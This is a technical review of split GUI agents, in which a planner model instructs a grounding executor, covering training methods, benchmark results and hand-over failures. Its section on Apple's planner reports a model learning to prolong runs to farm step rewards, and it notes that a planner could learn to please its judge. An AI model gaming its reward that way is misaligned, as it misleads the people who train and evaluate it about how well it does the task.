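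A flaw in data processing can look like evidence for a training method. In *Decoupling What from Where*, Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) tested whether a 2-billion-parameter grounder benefits from being told the action type, which a planner could supply. Three ways of supplying it seemed to help, each raising the hit rate (the share of predictions that landed near the target) by five to seven points. But the dataset records typing actions with a position off the screen, and the researchers' code had moved these positions to the top-left corner. A model that didn't know the action type therefore learned to click too close to that corner. When the researchers removed the typing actions, the hit rate of the model without the action type rose by nearly seven points, and supplying the type gave no further increase. Supplying a wrong type ruined the accuracy of every model that received the type as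 input.

Correct instructions can still be too uniform. People might describe the same button as the red X, the button in the top-right corner, the one that closes the file manager, or the way to get rid of this screen. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write descriptions of these four kinds (appearance, location, function and intent) for each target. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, UI-Ins-7B, to read one description, write another, and then give the coordinates. During RL, the model could choose how to reword the instruction and was rewarded when its predicted point fell inside the target's box.

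A model writes from left to right, so UI-Ins-7B, which writes its new description first, can use it when picking the coordinates. LAMO-3B's published grounding prompt has the model give the coordinates before the fuller description, so the description can help only through what the model learned in training.

Rewording also gave RL more varied answers to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that after SFT on coordinates alone, a model tends to give nearly the same answer every time, so GRPO has few differences to learn from. After 100 steps of RL, such a model had fallen from 37.0% to 34.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while one that had learned to reword rose from 37.1% to 46.0%. The fall may not be permanent, since a version that never reworded reached 44.8% in a separate experiment. The full UI-Ins-7B reached 52.2%. By contrast, free-form reasoning before each answer made no difference to one model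 and lowered another's score by about three points.

Chen and colleagues also tested UI-Ins-7B as an executor, with GPT-5 as the planner. It completed 74.1% of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 50.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the additional training. The two models have the same size and origin, so the 28-task difference comes from training.

### Finding a target from one's own description

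GPT-4.1 wrote all the UI-Ins descriptions before training began, so the model saw a fixed set. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write new descriptions as it trains. Its main model, BiGrounder-4B, started from Qwen3-VL-4B.

The SFT stage uses about 4.5 million examples. In half of them, the model receives an instruction and finds the target. The other half uses the same items in reverse, so the model receives the target's position and writes the instruction.

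In the RL stage, the model does both in turn:

1. It receives a screenshot and the position of a target, and writes four instructions for it.
2. A program compares each instruction with the original one using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from about 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.85, the original instruction takes its place in the next step.
3. The model makes four attempts to find the target from each instruction, without being given the position.
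4. Each attempt earns a reward if it hits the target. A written instruction earns its BERTScore as a reward, but only if the score was at least 0.85 and at least one of the four attempts succeeded.

The last condition is there because similar sentences can refer to different buttons. In one example, the original instruction was to click a star to save the page, but the model wrote one to click the star to follow the repository, which scored 0.86 but described a different element. Shi and colleagues checked 300 written instructions by hand and found 27 wrong ones. The BERTScore threshold alone rejected five of these. The requirement to find the target again rejected 25, but also rejected 13 correct instructions.

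BiGrounder-4B found 66.6% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 59.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B before training. SFT accounts for less than one point of this gain. RL on finding targets alone reached 63.7%, or 63.9% when Shi and colleagues gave it as many total attempts as the full method. Learning to write instructions during RL therefore added almost three points.

One test of sensitivity to wording used 564 screen elements, each with its original instruction and three more that GPT-4o wrote with the same meaning and level of detail. People checked GPT-4o's versions.

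| Model | Original wording | All four | At least one of four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.3% | 56.0% | 73.4% | 17.4 |
| After SFT | 65.7% | 56.8% | 73.6% | 16.8 |
| After RL on finding targets only | 67.4% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 16.3 |
| BiGrounder-4B | 69.5% | 60.5% | 75.3% | 14.8 |

The gap is the share of elements that a model finds under some wordings but not others. BiGrounder-4B reduced the number of such elements from about 98 to 83, a modest improvement for a method designed to address this problem. These rewordings do not test instructions that leave out details, which a planner may also produce.

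The gains on live tasks were even smaller. With GPT-4o as planner, BiGrounder-4B completed 72.4% of AndroidWorld tasks and 42.8% of OSWorld tasks, averaged over three runs. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B completed 68.9% and 40.2%, so training added about four tasks out of 116 on AndroidWorld and ten out of 369 on OSWorld. Shi and colleagues also list much lower scores for older executors, such as 32.8% on AndroidWorld for UGround. The UGround paper reported exactly the same figure in 2024, so it probably comes from a different harness and is little help in comparing the executors.

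Training improved UI-Ins-7B far more than BiGrounder-4B. Their planners differed, but the accuracy of their base models probably matters more. Before training, UI-Ins-7B's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, located about a quarter of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, while BiGrounder-4B's, Qwen3-VL-4B, located well over half and so had less room to improve.

One clear weakness of BiGrounder-4B is that it doesn't refuse when an instruction describes an element that isn't on the screen. The dataset behind the wording test includes such instructions, and BiGrounder correctly refused none of them, while GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, another small model from 2026, correctly refused 29.6%. BiGrounder's training tasks all start from a target that exists, so the model gets no practice in refusing. If a planner describes a missing button, BiGrounder will click on something else.

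### Why a good end-to-end agent can be a poor executor

A good executor needs more than good grounding. Wang and colleagues tested different executors with the same planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an official 39-task subset of OSWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. Each executor used the prompt its developers recommend.

| Executor | Type of model | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
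| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | general | 43.6% | 17 |
| LAMO-3B | trained for several roles | 38.5% | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 33.3% | 13 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | end-to-end agent | 28.2% | 11 |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | end-to-end agent | 10.3% | 4 |

Each of the first three models is only two tasks ahead of the next, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues describe LAMO-3B as 36.5% better than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but the difference is only four tasks. The result for InfiGUI-R1-3B is harder to attribute to chance. It started from the same base model as LAMO-3B and scores almost the same on ScreenSpot-Pro (35.7% and 36.1%), yet it completed 11 fewer tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did no better than LAMO-3B despite a much higher ScreenSpot-Pro score of 49.6%.

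Wang and colleagues blame end-to-end training, which combines reasoning and action in one fixed routine. This is plausible because an end-to-end agent has learned to treat the text in its prompt as a user's goal and to work out the steps itself. If a planner sends it "click the File menu", it may reason about what the user wants from that menu and choose a different action, or declare the task complete because the menu is already open. LAMO-3B, by contrast, was trained on many examples in which the right response to an instruction was to carry out that one action.

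But the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. The planner is prompted to use keyboard shortcuts whenever possible, so an executor with little practice in shortcuts would fail many steps even if it could otherwise follow the planner's instructions. A recommended prompt written for whole tasks may also work poorly with step instructions.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Empowering GUI Agents via Autonomous Experience Exploration and Hindsight Experience Utilization* (2026) compares models trained on tasks at different levels of detail. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on low-level tasks got 80.5% of them right but only 9.1% of the corresponding high-level ones. Training on high-level tasks transferred much better to the other levels. This suggests that an end-to-end agent should already have most of the skills it needs to follow simple instructions. If so, InfiGUI-R1-3B's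 problem may lie in its prompt format and available actions, which would be easier to fix than its grounding or reasoning. A fairer test would be to train one base model on low-level tasks and another copy on high-level tasks, using the same recordings, and then run both with the same planner.

### How small can a grounder be?

Most specialised grounders are larger than LAMO-3B. *GlassGround* (2026), which tests grounding on photographs of screens taken with smart glasses, used eight specialised models that were current in November 2026. Four had 8 or 9 billion parameters and the others had 27 to 35 billion. Some developers have trained much smaller ones.

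In *GoClick*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained grounders with 230 million and 800 million parameters. They built them on Florence-2, an encoder-decoder model in which one part of the network reads the screenshot and the instruction and a separate part writes the answer. Most current language models are decoder-only and use a single stack of layers for both jobs. The 800-million-parameter GoClick found 81.1% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot. Decoder-only models trained on the same 3.8 million examples found 22.2% at about the same size and 76.5% at 2 billion parameters. The models had different earlier training, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

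A model this small is sensitive to its training data. GoClick improved when its developers cut the training set from 10.8 million examples to 3.8 million, in part by removing screenshots from Android versions dating back to 2011. They also removed tasks in which the model describes the element at a given position, because these tasks didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found description tasks useful for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The GoClick team's explanation is that Florence-2 lacks a strong language model and struggles to write detailed descriptions.

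GoClick has no published ScreenSpot-Pro score, and it is trained on screenshots shrunk to 768 by 768 pixels. At that size, an average ScreenSpot-Pro target on a 3,840-pixel-wide screen would be about 15 pixels across. On a sample of AndroidControl, GPT-4o got 42.5% of steps right with the larger GoClick model as its executor, 39.0% by picking from labelled boxes, and 19.5% by giving coordinates itself.

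In *BrowserVLM*, Gupta, Sonti and Sonti describe a grounder from their company, BrowserOS, that takes a different approach to small targets. It selects a patch of the image, then a smaller patch within it, and finally a point within that, instead of writing coordinates as text. Its precision therefore does not fall as the screenshot gets larger. The company gives the model's size as 0.54 billion parameters, but this leaves out the part that processes the image, which adds about 0.4 billion. In the company's own tests, BrowserVLM found 36.4% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets, about the same as LAMO-3B and UI-TARS-7B, an end-to-end model from 2025.

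| Model | Parameters | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoClick, smaller version | 0.23 billion | 75.2% | not reported |
| GoClick, larger version | 0.8 billion | 81.1% | not reported |
| BrowserVLM | 0.94 billion in total | 79.1% | 36.4% |
| LAMO-3B | 3 billion | 86.4% | 36.1% |
| BiGrounder-3B | 3 billion | 91.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no extra training | 4 billion | 93.5% | 59.3% |
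| BiGrounder-4B | 4 billion | 93.9% | 66.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 4 billion | 93.2% | 66.8% |
| BiGrounder-7B | 7 billion | 92.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 9 billion | 91.8% | 65.2% |

Accuracy depends less on size than one might expect. When Shi and colleagues applied their method to two models from the older Qwen2.5-VL family, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added only 1.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. The newer 4-billion-parameter base model beat the trained 7-billion one by more than five points with no extra training, and by almost 13 after the same kind of training. Training also matters. BiGrounder-3B scores 16 points higher than LAMO-3B, which has the same base model, although BiGrounder-3B had about nine times as much training data and only had to learn grounding.

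Larger models still do somewhat better on harder descriptions. On UI-Vision, a desktop benchmark that includes targets described by their function or their position relative to other elements, the 8-billion-parameter model in *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) scored 49.9% and BiGrounder-4B scored 46.6%. Accuracy drops much more steeply below one billion parameters. BrowserVLM finds nearly four in five targets on the easy benchmark but little more than a third on professional software, where a planner relying on it would often need to recover from missed clicks.

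## Which half needs the larger model and the training?

Most researchers who build split agents give the planner the larger model and train the planner rather than the executor. The evidence for this choice is strongest when the planner writes an instruction for every action, and weaker when it gives the executor subtasks. Some recent planners are themselves small models.

### Scaling one role at a time

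In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this question with a web agent that has three roles. At each turn, the planner updates its plan and writes the next step, and the actor (the executor) turns that step into an action. A memory manager supplies summaries of similar tasks the agent completed earlier. They used a larger model in one role at a time while keeping the other two fixed, then in all three together. The models were Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks came from the Amazon, Google Maps and Allrecipes parts of WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites.

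They fitted a line to each set of results:

y = α log(x) + β

Here y is the success rate in per cent and x is the model's size in billions of parameters. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 gives values close to the reported scores. The slope α is then the gain in percentage points when the model is ten times larger. R² is the share of the variation in success rate that the line explains.

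| Role enlarged | Slope α | R² | Intercept β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 | 12.7 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 | 13.0 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 | 12.7 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 | 18.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the planner is the main bottleneck and that enlarging it alone gains about as much as enlarging everything. The first conclusion is plausible but far from certain. The actor's slope is three quarters of the planner's, and with only four models per line, these R² values imply a standard error of about five points on each slope, more than the difference between the slopes.

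The model sizes are also uncertain. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's only estimate for a closed model is 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, which isn't among the four models listed for this experiment. A wrong guess would change all the slopes similarly, so it matters less for their ranking.

The comparison with enlarging all three roles' models is misleading. The two slopes are similar, but the line for all three roles is about five points higher at every size. All the lines should also meet at the size of the fixed models, where they describe the same agent. But at 3 billion parameters they give success rates from 15% to 26%, and they are further apart at larger sizes.

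The actor also had an easier task than most executors. It received a numbered list of the page's elements and replied with a number, so it did not have to locate anything by pixel coordinates. A small actor that can do this may still miss small buttons in a screenshot.

### When the executor is the bottleneck

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*. They gave three inexpensive models, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, plans based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. Even with these plans, the models failed mainly in carrying out the steps. GPT-5 nano's own plans were wordy but fairly complete, omitting only about 4% of the steps in the reference plans.

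The teams disagree partly because they divide planning and execution differently. The reference plans averaged three subgoals for tasks that took about seven actions, so the executor had to work out two or three actions for each subgoal. Wu and colleagues would count that as the planner's work. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, whose planner also hands over subtasks, errors by individual executors were the most common type of failure.

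An executor that receives subtasks needs some planning ability, as Zhang's test with a 9-billion-parameter executor showed. An executor that receives single steps can be much smaller, but it still has to suit the job. In Wang and colleagues' OSWorld test, changing only the executor made a large difference.

### What splitting adds by itself

Wu and colleagues also gave every role to the same model, so that the only change was the split. These are the success rates on four WebVoyager sites:

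| Model | Single model | Planner and actor | With memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 40.7% | 43.6% |

Splitting added 28 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the split, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well as Gemini. This is hard to reconcile with the fitted line, on which making the model in every role ten times larger adds almost 16 points.

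Some of the gain probably comes from extra calls and better prompting. The single model had to reason and choose an action in one reply. The split agent made two or three calls per step, kept a written plan of three to five steps, and had instructions not to repeat failed actions. In an example published with *Planner Matters!*, the agents had to find a product priced between $50 and $100 on Amazon. The single agent typed the whole request into the search bar and scrolled through unsuitable results until it reached the 15-step limit. The split agent's planner identified the results as mixed and instructed the actor to use the price filter. A single model prompted to keep and revise a plan might have done the same, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

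They argue that the gain is too large for extra computation to explain, and they report similar running times for the single and split agents. But the split agent's scores in that timing comparison are those of a version trained with RL, so the two agents differ in training as well as structure. The gain was also much smaller on OSWorld, where splitting raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 3.9% to 5.3% and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 18.1% to 22.1%.

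Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on phones. They prompted one model to act as planner, executor and state tracker in turn, and measured the share of correct steps on GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded tasks that span several apps.

| Model | Alone | In all three roles |
|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | 32.5% | 14.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 35.8% | 37.5% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 39.6% | 53.9% |

Here the smallest model lost more than half its accuracy and the largest gained the most, so extra calls don't help if the model can't write a useful instruction. UI-R1-3B was trained with RL to choose actions, not to instruct another model. LAMO-3B is just as small but was trained for each of its roles, and it gained almost 11 points from splitting the task into four roles. A general model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B may benefit for a different reason. It can already describe a sensible plan but often fails to turn it into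 an action in the same reply.

### Why the planner gets the reinforcement learning

Grounding usually has a right answer that an annotator can mark in advance. If the instruction is "tap the plus button", any point inside the button is correct, regardless of the user's goal or earlier steps. A large set of screenshots with marked targets can represent the task well, so grounding is suitable for SFT.

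Planning often has several right answers. An agent might find a note by scrolling through the list or by searching for its title, but SFT treats everything except the demonstrator's choice as an error. Demonstrations also contain few mistakes, so the model rarely sees the screen that follows a wrong tap and has little chance to learn to recover. In RL, the model reaches such screens through its own mistakes and earns more reward when it recovers.

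Duan and colleagues use this argument to justify SFT for their grounder and RL for their planner. The contrast is real but not absolute, since RL improved grounding more than SFT did in both LAMO-3B and BiGrounder-4B. Grounding and planning differ more clearly in how easily they can be tested. A program can check a click against a box on a stored screenshot almost instantly, whereas a fair test of a plan requires a live device and some way to judge the outcome. Grounding also seems to need less deliberation. Bai and colleagues cite GUI-G1, which found that longer reasoning before answering can make grounders worse.

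### Training a planner through its executor

A cheaper way to train a planner is to let a frozen executor try its instructions on recorded screens. Freezing means that training leaves the executor's parameters unchanged. Deng and colleagues did this in CES, whose planner has 7 billion parameters and whose state tracker has 4 billion. After a short round of SFT, the planner writes four instructions for each recorded step. The executor, GUI-R1-7B, acts on each one, and a program compares its action with the recorded one:

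R = 0.1 · format + 0.9 · (0.2 · type + 0.8 · details)

Each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Suppose the recorded action is a tap on the plus button. An instruction earns 1 if the executor taps that button, 0.28 if it taps elsewhere, and 0.1, for format alone, if it scrolls. Training therefore favours instructions that this executor follows correctly, and nobody needs to grade the wording. In a second stage, the planner is frozen as well, and the state tracker is rewarded based on the actions that follow from its summaries.

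On GUI-Odyssey, GUI-R1-7B got 38.8% of steps right alone and 53.7% with the trained planner and tracker. When the planner and tracker were trained with SFT but no RL, it got 42.9%. With GPT-5 prompted to fill both roles, it got only 42.5%.

That does not show that the 7-billion-parameter planner is better than GPT-5, because the RL data came from GUI-Odyssey's training set and the test accepts only the recorded route. On AMEX, another set of recorded phone tasks, the executor did worse with GPT-5's instructions (35.8%) than alone (43.7%), which suggests a problem with the scoring or with the match between the two models. Deng and colleagues did not run any of these agents on live tasks.

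The results show that training can compensate for size. With the untrained GUI-Owl-32B in all three roles, 53.9% of steps on GUI-Odyssey were correct. Using small trained models for planning and tracking raised this to 56.8%, but on AMEX the same change lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 52.1%. A 3-billion-parameter planner did significantly worse than larger ones, and the tracker gained little beyond 4 billion parameters.

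Training the planner also left the executor as the weak point. Planning errors fell from 12% to 4% and cases of losing track of the task fell from 14% to 2%, but errors in reading the screen hardly changed. With the same trained planner and tracker, accuracy on GUI-Odyssey ranged from 38.0% with a 3-billion-parameter executor to 56.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Two 7-billion-parameter executors differed by seven percentage points, and the better one had supplied the rewards in training.

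In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to scientific software, where demonstrations are scarce. Their planner is Qwen2.5-VL-32B and their frozen executor is UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They used the agent's own attempts at generated tasks instead of human recordings. A judge model selected the successful attempts, and they rewarded the planner when its instruction led the executor to an action like the one in a successful attempt.

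They trained a separate planner for each of four programs because RL on all four together worked less well. The four specialists then produced 770 successful runs, and a fresh copy of the original planner learned from these by SFT. On ScienceBoard, averaged over eight attempts per task, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone | 7.6% |
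| Four specialist planners with the executor | 14.4% |
| One general planner with the executor | 21.0% |

SFT produced the best planner here, so planning does not always require RL at the final stage. But the RL-trained specialists had already found the solutions, and SFT combined what they had learned. It is unclear how much RL contributed, because the published results do not include an untrained pairing of these two models.

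The method also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. When one 72-billion-parameter model judged runs on ScienceBoard, only 41.5% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. Combining four rounds of votes from two models raised this to 69.5%, so about three in ten accepted examples were still wrong.

### Training both halves

A frozen executor can hold back a planner that keeps improving. Zhao and colleagues therefore train both halves in Co-EPG, which repeats this process three times:

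1. A group of models writes plans for recorded steps, and other models try to find the target from each plan. Only plans that lead to the right target stay in the training data.
2. The planner and the grounder both learn from this data by SFT.
3. The planner goes through GRPO. It writes seven plans for each step, and three grounders try to follow them. A plan earns nothing if its action type or text is wrong. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted share of grounders that hit the target.
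4. The improved planner and grounder join the models that prepare the next round's data.

Better plans improve the grounder's training data, and the planner's rewards become more reliable as the grounder improves. In one example, the planner went from describing a field as "miles input field" to using its exact label, "MILES FROM LOCATION", which is easier to find.

Using three grounders reduces the risk that the planner adapts to one model's mistakes. With only the trained grounder as judge, the final score was 56.5%, compared with 58.4% for all three. The weights are meant to favour the trained grounder and any grounder that is confident in its answer:

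wⱼ = exp(σⱼcⱼ) / Σₙ exp(σₙcₙ)

Here σⱼ is a fixed setting, 2 for the trained grounder and 1 for the others, and cⱼ is the average log-probability of the coordinates. Log-probabilities are negative, so a higher σ lowers the weight. If all three grounders have c = −0.1, the trained one gets 31% of the weight and the others get 34% each. Either the code differs from the published formula or the setting does the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues intended.

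On Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, an end-to-end 7-billion-parameter model got 50.1% of steps right. The split agent scored 53.5% after one round of training and 58.4% after three. The split agent had an advantage in the first comparison because it uses two models of that size and, by the paper's definition of a round, its planner had already been through GRPO. The gain of about five points between rounds one and three is better evidence that repeated training helps. It doesn't prove that both the planner and the grounder need it, because Zhao and colleagues don't report a version that trains the planner for three rounds with a frozen grounder.

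### Rewards from live runs

CES and Co-EPG reward the planner one recorded step at a time, so its mistakes never affect the later steps it is trained on. Wu and colleagues instead trained their planner on 320 tasks on live websites. A 32-billion-parameter judge scored each complete run 1, 3 or 5, and every plan in the run received the same reward. This signal is crude because a good plan in a failed run gets the same reward as the plan that caused the failure.

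Reinforcement learning (RL) on a 7-billion-parameter planner, with two frozen 3-billion-parameter models as actor and memory manager, raised average success on nine groups of web tasks from 27.4% to 35.1%. The same RL raised a single 7-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 26.1%. The split agent finished nine points ahead, but the single model gained more. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the planner, RL added only 0.6 points.

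The judge is a concern here too, because the same model gave the training rewards and scored most of the test tasks. The planner could have learned what that judge scores highly. The judge's score matched the majority of three people on 88 of 100 runs. On the Wikipedia tasks, which have known answers, RL raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 41% to 44% but lowered the Qwen3-VL-8B version from 54% to 51%.

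Wu and colleagues also compared training the planner, the actor, or both. Average success across four sites was about 48% with planner training, 40% with actor training and 41% with both. Nearly all of the planner-training advantage came from Amazon and Allrecipes. The three versions tied on Google Maps, and training both worked best on Coursera. The version that trained both used one set of parameters for the two roles, so the test doesn't show what would happen if two separate models were trained together.

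### Apple's planner

Duan and colleagues rewarded their planner during each run as well as at the end. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B and first trained it on human demonstrations, for which Gemini wrote the missing reasoning. They then trained it on up to 512 virtual iPhones at once, while keeping the grounder frozen.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compares the screens before and after each action. The planner gets 1 point if the action made progress and its reasoning matched the screen, 0 if not, and −2 if the task was already complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges the whole run:

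| End of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task complete, and the planner says so | +2 |
| Stopped by an outside barrier such as a paywall | +0.5 |
| Step limit reached | −0.75 |
| Planner wrongly says that the task is complete | −1 |
| Empty or unreadable output | −2 |

An earlier version gave 1 point for each good step and 10 for completing the task, with no penalties. An agent that finished in eight steps could earn 18 points, while one that spent all 30 steps on actions that looked useful could earn 30 without finishing. The planner learned to prolong its runs. In the new version, the return for an action at step t is

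Gₜ = R_end + rₜ + ½rₜ₊₁ + ¼rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward for a step and R_end the reward for the whole run. However long the run, the step rewards can never add up to more than 2. Early in a long run of good steps, an action that leads to completion has a return of almost 4, while one that leads to the step limit has at most 1.25. The final reward keeps its full value at every step, so the planner still gets credit for an early action that pays off much later.

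Duan and colleagues use PPO, an RL method in which a second model, the critic, predicts the return from each screen. Training reinforces actions that do better than predicted. GRPO would have combined all the rewards in a run into one number, losing information about which steps were good. In a variant called GiGPPO, the critic's input also includes the most similar screen from another attempt at the same task and the result of that attempt.

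The planner was tested on UINavBench, which uses real iPhone apps; iOSWorld, which uses invented ones; and AndroidWorld. The larger models in the table served as planners in the same system.

| Planner | UINavBench | iOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 16.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 8B, PPO with final reward only | 21.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| 8B, PPO with both rewards | 32.4% | 2.3% | 32.8% |
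| 8B, GiGPPO with both rewards | 28.4% | 9.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.4% | 12.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6% | 19.5% | 49.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter planner matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on real iPhone apps, the kind it had trained on, so a planner doesn't have to be large if it can train on the software it will use. Gemini was far ahead on the other two benchmarks. The small planner that scored highest on UINavBench completed only about three of iOSWorld's 133 tasks, fewer than before RL. Some of the later versions searched for one of the invented apps, found a real app with the same name, and tried to install it from the App Store.

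RL also taught skills that apply beyond particular iPhone apps, since success on AndroidWorld rose sevenfold without any RL on Android. In one run on an iPhone, the GiGPPO planner entered the starting point of a journey as its destination by mistake, then restarted the search. On the same task, the planner with only SFT repeatedly tried to set the starting point until it ran out of steps.

Only some of these tests used a small executor. On UINavBench, Apple's 3-billion-parameter grounder handled everything except swipes, but on iOSWorld and AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.5 Flash did all the grounding. The 32.8% score on AndroidWorld therefore comes from a small planner with a large executor, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

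Duan and colleagues chose these grounders by testing several with the SFT planner. On UINavBench, the small grounder with Gemini for swipes scored 16.7%, compared with 14.7% for Gemini alone. On iOSWorld, Gemini alone scored 4.5%, the small grounder alone 3.0%, and the combination 1.5%. These differences amount to only a few tasks and are much smaller than the gains from training the planner. But the SFT planner failed more than four tasks in five, so the choice of grounder had little chance to make a difference, and they did not repeat the comparison with the RL-trained planner. They published no comparison for AndroidWorld and chose Gemini because Android screens look unlike the small grounder's training data.

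## What goes wrong between the two models?

A split agent can fail even when the planner chooses a sensible next step and the executor clicks accurately. The planner's message may not single out one element, or it may ask for something that the executor can't do. An error may go unreported, or the two models may read the same screen differently.

### Failures at the hand-over

The planner's description of an element may match several on the screen. A clock app might list three alarms, each with its own switch, and the planner might write "turn off the alarm". An executor that hasn't seen the user's goal has to guess which one. Other descriptions match nothing exactly. The planner might ask for a "Save" button when the app has only a tick, and an executor that recognises what the tick does can still succeed. If the screen has no such control, the executor may click something else, as BiGrounder-4B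 did throughout its refusal test. Wang and colleagues name sparsely described elements and cluttered layouts as the two practical problems in grounding.

An instruction can also be clear but impossible to carry out. If the planner writes "tap Save" while the Save button is greyed out because the title field is empty, the executor can tap the correct button and nothing will happen. On desktops, the right control is often hidden until the agent opens a menu. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a bookmark folder in a browser, which required an operation not visible on the screen. The agent pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.

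Such problems get worse if the executor doesn't report them. Suppose its subtask is to attach a beach photo to an email, and the file picker opens on an empty folder. A good executor would hand control back and report that the photo is missing, but a poor one might keep opening folders until it reaches the step limit, or attach a different picture. Zhang's 9-billion-parameter executor had this weakness, since it almost never returned BREAK. A grounder that can only return coordinates can't report a problem.

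When the executor's action fails, the planner may assume that it worked. For example, a tap meant for Save may land just beside the button, leaving the note open and unsaved. If the planner overlooks this on the new screenshot, it may next tell the executor to leave the app, which could discard the note. *GUITAR* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, lists failure to perceive what an action changed as a recurring problem.

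Even strong models recover poorly from mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares eleven models on 169 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate (63.9%) but the lowest measured recovery rate. The recovery rates are not fully comparable, because each model is scored on recovery from its own mistakes, and a strong model's mistakes may be harder to fix.

Finally, the two models may disagree about what is on the screen. Suppose Wi-Fi is on, but the planner reads the switch as off and writes "turn on Wi-Fi". If the executor taps the switch, it turns Wi-Fi off. If the executor reads the switch correctly, it may do nothing and return DONE, and the planner then sends the same instruction again. The messages don't reveal the disagreement because neither includes what the model read on the screen.

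### Measuring disagreement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, made both models state it. In their system, ConPAct, the planner and the executor each fill in the same short form about the current screen along with their normal reply. The desktop form has four fields:

| Field | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| active_app | application in front | one of 12 names such as Chrome or terminal, other, unknown |
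| overlay | whether a menu or dialog is open | none, menu, dialog, unknown |
| target_visible | how much of what the task concerns is on the screen | yes, partial, no, unknown |
| goal_state | whether the screen shows the user's whole task to be complete | met, unmet, unknown |

A program compares the two forms when control passes from the planner to the executor, before any action changes the screen. Neither model has seen the other's form at this point. For each hand-over, the program computes

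d = 1 if at least one field differs, otherwise 0

The mismatch rate is the average of d over all hand-overs where both forms are valid and contain no "unknown". If the planner's form lists a word processor with no overlay and the executor's form lists the same word processor with a dialog open, that hand-over counts as a mismatch. The program doesn't need the right answer to compare the forms, so it can run during ordinary use. But the comparison doesn't show which model is wrong, and it misses any mistake that both models make.

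The published mismatch rates come from two grid games, where the researchers could also check each form against the game's true state. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in MiniGrid, the player finds objects, opens doors and avoids obstacles. The Sokoban form asks for three counts of boxes and targets and for what lies on each side of the player. Li and colleagues ran 16 combinations of planner and executor on 350 levels, eight times each.

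GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the failed runs. It found a mismatch in 85.0% of them and a failure to follow an instruction in 31.1%; some runs had both. It attributed only 8.4% to weak planning or execution alone.

These figures show that mismatch is common, but they don't show that it caused 85% of the failures. A run contains many hand-overs, and one mismatch is enough for the whole run to count. Of all runs in which the executor followed every instruction, 82.9% contained a mismatch. The classification also favours mismatch, because a failure could count as weak planning or execution only if it involved neither a mismatch nor disobedience. Failures by an executor too weak to read the board are therefore counted as mismatch.

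### A weaker executor disagrees more

Mismatch rose when a strong planner worked with a weaker executor. This table combines the results for both games. A form counts as correct only if every field is right.

| Planner | Executor | Mismatch | Planner's form correct | Executor's form correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 88.2% | 76.4% | 86.3% |
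| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 87.6% | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6% | 53.7% | 45.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.9% | 52.0% | 24.1% | 47.2% |
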